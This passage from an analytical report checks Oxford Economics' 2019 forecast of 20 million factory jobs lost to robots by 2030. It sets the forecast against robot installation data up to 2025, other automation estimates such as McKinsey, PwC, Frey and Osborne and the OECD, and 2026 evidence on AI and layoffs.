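Oxford Economics' forecast implies about 235 million factory workers in 2030 before any losses to robots. Even if all of them lost their jobs, the total would be below McKinsey's midpoint of 400 million and far below its maximum of 800 million. Most of McKinsey's displaced work must therefore be outside factories, and Oxford Economics studied only factories. Oxford Economics' 20 million would be 5% of McKinsey's midpoint and 2.5% of its maximum.

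| Estimate | What it counts | Technology | Sector | Place | Date | Gross or net | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, 2019 | Jobs displaced | Industrial robots | Manufacturing | World | 2030 | Gross | Up to 20 million |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Jobs at high risk, by occupation | Machine learning and mobile robots | All | United States | Perhaps 10 to 20 years | Neither; risk only | 47% |
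| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Jobs at high risk, by task | As in Frey and Osborne | All | 21 OECD countries | About 20 years | Neither; risk only | 9% |
| PwC, February 2018 | Jobs at high risk, by task | AI, robots and other automation | All | 29 countries | Mid-2030s | Neither; risk only | About 30% |
| PwC, July 2018 | Jobs displaced and created | AI, robots, drones and driverless vehicles | All | Britain | 2037 | Both | 7.0 million displaced, 7.2 million created |
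| McKinsey, 2017 | Work displaced, in full-time workers | All automation | All | World | 2030 | Gross | 400 million midpoint, 800 million maximum |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Workers who may need a new occupation | AI and other automation | All | United States | About 2035 | After new demand for labor | 11 million (6 to 16 million) |

The lack of a contradiction is little support for either number, because McKinsey's range runs from near zero to 800 million and almost any forecast about robots would fit inside it. The rest of the table contains little about China, the country that matters most to the robot forecast. *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019), a review from Oxford University, notes that the OECD studies don't deal directly with developing countries, while McKinsey's does.

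The closest comparison is with PwC's estimate for British factories. Oxford Economics forecast a global loss of 8.5% of factory jobs in eleven years, or about 0.8% a year, while PwC estimated that 30% would be displaced in twenty years, or about 1.8% a year. Both could be right, since PwC's figure covers only Britain and includes the effects of software and AI. But the 20 million looks fairly moderate by comparison.

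## How the forecasts compare with data up to 2026

The world has more than twice as many industrial robots as when Oxford Economics made its forecast, but the number is growing far too slowly to reach 20 million by 2030. The effect on jobs is much harder to check, because nobody counts the people factories would have employed without robots.

### Robots in use

Factories had 4.66 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). China had 43.5% of them, or about 2.03 million. The federation's 2026 announcement, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, puts the total for 2025 at 5 million, up 9%. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 354,000 of them in China.

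The number of robots would have to grow by about 32% a year to rise from 5 million to 20 million by the end of 2030. At 9% a year, it would reach about 7.7 million. Even the lower total of 14.75 million, calculated backward from the 20 million lost jobs, would require growth of 24% a year. The table compares the federation's counts with steady growth from the 2.25 million robots that Oxford Economics started from in 2019.

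| End of year | Robots counted | Steady path to 14.75 million | Steady path to 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.3 million | 4.5 million | 5.0 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 5.3 million | 6.1 million |
| 2025 | 5.0 million | 6.3 million | 7.4 million |
| 2030 | 7.7 million, if growth stays at 9% | 14.75 million | 20 million |

Even if the firm expected slow growth at first and a surge later, reaching 20 million robots would now require adding 3 million a year on top of replacements, about five times as many as factories installed in 2025.

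If each robot displaces 1.6 jobs, the 2.75 million robots added since the report displaced about 4.4 million jobs by 2025. With 9% growth, the figure for 2030 would be about 8.7 million, less than half the 20 million forecast. This calculation tests only the forecast of robot numbers and assumes that the 1.6 figure is right. The loss by 2030 would be 5.4 million at one job per robot and 10.9 million at two, the early German estimate.

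The shortfall extends beyond China. American factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, the third-highest number on record, and South Korean factories installed 30,000. Factories in the European Union installed 67,800 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports an 11% fall in 2025, to about 60,000. The next table is based on the generous assumption that each place installs as many robots as in 2025 in all eleven years from 2020 to 2030, and never retires one.

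| Place | Robots installed in 2025 | Jobs displaced over 11 years, at 1.6 per robot | Oxford Economics' forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 6.2 million | More than 11 million |
| European Union | About 60,000 | 1.1 million | Just under 2 million |
| United States | About 38,500 | 0.7 million | Just under 1.7 million |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 0.5 million | Just under 0.8 million |

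The real Chinese numbers may be lower than reported. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in the Center for Strategic and International Studies study *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* that Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies.

### The firm's own review

In December 2024 Oxford Economics looked back at its forecast. Lambert wrote that the prediction of rapid robot adoption in manufacturing "was on target" and that robots were changing the world "ahead of schedule." As evidence he cited the federation's figures showing that robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, had surged in China and South Korea. He also cited the spread of collaborative robots, which work alongside people, in places from Amazon warehouses to operating rooms. He didn't compare the number of robots in use with the number forecast.

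The claim that the forecast was "on target" was easier to defend when it was made than it is now. The latest count available then, for 2023, was about 4.3 million robots worldwide, only slightly below the steady path to 14.75 million. But annual installations had already stopped growing. They stayed above 500,000 from 2021 to 2024 without passing the 2022 record, while they would have had to rise every year to meet the forecast.

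The review's evidence is weaker than the total would have been. Robot density can rise sharply from a low base and still fall far short of a forecast. South Korean factories have installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, with no upward trend. The job forecast did not cover warehouses or operating rooms.

Lambert also admitted that the firm had underestimated AI. It hadn't expected systems like GPT to mature so fast, reach so many users and then improve robots. As examples, he cited robots that can hang T-shirts or shape pizza dough. If AI is making robots useful for many more jobs, robot sales should eventually rise sharply, and the 11% rise in installations in 2025 could be an early sign.

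### Could AI or humanoid robots change the path?

The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to accelerate somewhat, rising to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecast already allows for AI and machine vision making robots more capable and easier to set up. Extending that trend by one year gives about 3.8 million new robots from 2026 to 2030. Even if factories retired none of their old robots, they would have 8.8 million in 2030, enough to displace about 10 million jobs at 1.6 each. The real total should be lower, because the federation assumes that robots leave service after 12 years.

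The federation's forecasts deserve some suspicion because it is a trade body, but they have lately been too low. It predicted 575,000 installations for 2025, and the result was over 600,000. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, is a little more cautious than the federation and expects sales of just over 760,000 robots in 2030, according to Wiley Industry News' *Forecast* (2026). Both the federation's and Interact Analysis's forecasts are far below the millions of robots a year now needed to meet the 2019 forecast. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by an average of 5% to 10% a year through 2029. At 10% growth, and again assuming no retirements, China would have about 4.8 million robots in 2030, compared with 14 million or 8 million in the different versions of the Oxford Economics study.

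Humanoid robots are the obvious candidate for a sudden change, because their human shape could in principle let them take over a workstation without anyone rebuilding the factory. The federation counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025, and many of those did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Its secretary general said carmakers were testing them in numbers ranging from one or two to dozens, according to a Reuters story carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Grant-Chapman and colleagues give a higher sales estimate of 16,000. The federation attributes the slow start partly to safety standards, high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case in industry, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

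This could change quickly. Bank of America's researchers estimate that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If the second number is for 2030 alone and shipments grow by the same percentage each year, the total for the five years is about 2.4 million. If all of these went to factories, adding them to the 8.8 million industrial robots would give 11.2 million. The federation counts humanoids separately, so they could displace factory workers without appearing in the statistics that Oxford Economics used.

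With robot numbers growing by 9% a year and 4.4 million jobs already displaced, every robot added after 2025 would have to displace nearly six jobs to bring the total to 20 million by 2030. That is more than three times the firm's estimate for past robots, although more capable machines might displace more workers each.

### Factory employment

Dividing the number of robots by robot density gives a rough count of factory workers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. With 5 million robots, that implies about 330 million employees worldwide. For China, Grant-Chapman and colleagues give a density of 166 in 2024, which corresponds to about 122 million employees.

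The 330 million is far more than the 235 million factory workers implied by Oxford Economics' forecast for 2030. The gap probably reflects different definitions of a factory worker rather than 95 million new hires, and such differences can easily outweigh the effect of robots. South Korea's robot density was 1,220 in 2024, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, but 1,066 in the federation's latest figures, even though Korean factories kept buying robots. The difference is more likely to come from a new way of counting workers than from a sudden change in the factories.

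Even a perfect count of factory employment wouldn't show how many jobs robots had displaced. The 4.4 million jobs implied by the robot numbers are 1.3% of 330 million, spread over six years. Swings in demand for cars or electronics can change employment by more than that in a single year, and the pandemic also closed factories and then disrupted their supplies.

Trade also makes the comparison harder, because it can change robot numbers and employment together. The International Federation of Robotics expects companies to build more factories in high-wage countries, partly in response to trade and industrial policy, and to buy robots for them. A new plant in Ohio would add both jobs and robots to the American totals, even if it employed half as many people as it would have without robots.

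Robots in one country can also lead to job losses in another. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a Chang'An car factory in Chongqing with more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles, which makes a car every minute at 20% less than the usual cost. If the factory takes customers from a foreign carmaker, that company may cut jobs while employment in China stays steady.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) directly compared robots and total employment, and found that countries where the number of robots grew faster between 2012 and 2019 did not have slower job growth. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison covers jobs of all kinds in a small group of mostly rich countries. The percentage growth in robots also tends to be highest where there were few to begin with, often in economies that were growing quickly anyway.

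Employment of metal and machinery workers fell over those years. Employment of assemblers grew faster than the average for all occupations, although the OECD had rated them among the most automatable workers.

### Tests of the rival estimates

There has been more time to test the studies of jobs at high risk than the robot forecast. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. They tested whether occupations with high scores had done worse than others, not whether 47% of jobs had disappeared, which they recognized would be unfair. They also tested the scores alongside an older method that simply sorts occupations into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, and found that the scores added nothing to it.

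The two economists, both at the University of Melbourne, blamed the experts' labels, which the scores depend on. The experts marked 37 of the 70 labelled occupations as fully automatable, apparently after reading little more than short descriptions. They were also told to assume that plenty of data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

Accountants and auditors were among the 37 occupations labelled automatable in 2013. Coelli and Borland objected that the work involves interpretation, which economists then usually thought AI could not do. That objection is weaker now, since by 2024 Lambert was writing that supposedly safe jobs in finance were no longer safe. The label may have been premature in 2013 but right about where automation was heading.

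Other high-risk scores look less accurate. Coelli and Borland's *Behind those headlines* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives the example of personal care. Frey and Osborne rated this work as high risk, but US employment in it nearly doubled in six years.

The OECD's follow-up was more favourable to its own estimates. Nedelkoska and Quintini had used survey data from 2012 to put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation, and the follow-up examined how employment in 38 occupations had changed by 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the safer half. Job tenure, adjusted for workers' ages, also fell more in riskier occupations, though only by about a month for each additional 10 percentage points of risk.

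There were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs rated highly automatable, yet only information technology professionals had faster job growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall. The OECD suggests this is because cheaper goods increase demand, the same reason Oxford Economics gave for new jobs.

These results are compatible with Coelli and Borland's. The OECD didn't check whether its risk scores predict better than a simple measure of routine work, so the scores may have worked mainly because risky jobs tend to be routine. Some of the slow growth may also come from offshoring, since routine jobs are relatively easy to move abroad.

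The OECD also found that in 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The employment rate of less educated people nevertheless held up, largely because there were fewer of them, as their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. They might have fared worse in a country where education levels were not rising.

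*Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reported that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and had an unemployment rate of 3.7%. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, had grown by 16.4% by the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score, had fallen by 8.9%. Across all occupations, ITIF found that higher scores went with worse job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26. The scores therefore accounted for about 7% of the differences in job growth between occupations.

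The weak correlation counts against Frey and Osborne's estimate more than the 16 million new jobs do. ITIF treated the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but it wasn't one, so job totals alone can't refute it. Refuting it would require evidence that machines still can't do the work.

If, as this defense holds, the 47% figure does not predict how many jobs will be lost, it is of little use to a government planning for unemployment. Frey and Osborne were also not entirely consistent about this. Coelli and Borland point to a passage in which Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon." That is a prediction, though a vague one, and the cases of underwriters and food preparation assistants are evidence against it.

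### AI and employment in 2026

Since 2023 the public argument has moved from factory robots to AI software, which mostly affects office work. Oxford Economics has been skeptical about job losses from AI too. The summary of its January 2026 briefing, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy*, says companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale." The firm doubted that AI would raise unemployment much over the next few years.

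Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, reports that American employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of the cuts recorded by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000. Oxford Economics suspected that some companies cite AI because investors like that explanation better than an admission that they hired too many people.

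Unemployment among American graduates reached 5.5% in March 2025, and some observers blamed AI for taking over entry-level work. Oxford Economics thought a weak economy and a growing supply of graduates were more likely causes. It noted that graduate unemployment had risen most in countries with the weakest labor markets.

Layoff announcements are an incomplete guide, though, because they leave out people who were never hired. By the definition Oxford Economics used for robots, a company that uses AI instead of hiring ten junior analysts has displaced ten jobs.

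The firm's other test, which avoids this problem, was to look for faster productivity growth, as Dean Baker did in his criticism of robot forecasts. The firm generally found none, though it added that this could change quickly. The test can detect only large effects, so it would probably miss the effect of factory robots. Displacing 4.4 million of 235 million jobs would raise output per factory worker by about 0.3% a year, too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

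Later figures still showed no wave of layoffs. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (August 2026) reported that redundancies in the United States and Britain were not unusually high, and that new American claims for unemployment benefits fell in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969. Executives surveyed in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their workforces by only 0.7% over three years. The executives may be underestimating a technology that is improving quickly, and layoffs can be low even when hiring is weak.

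Oxford Economics left software out of its robot forecast, so none of these numbers can count toward the 20 million.
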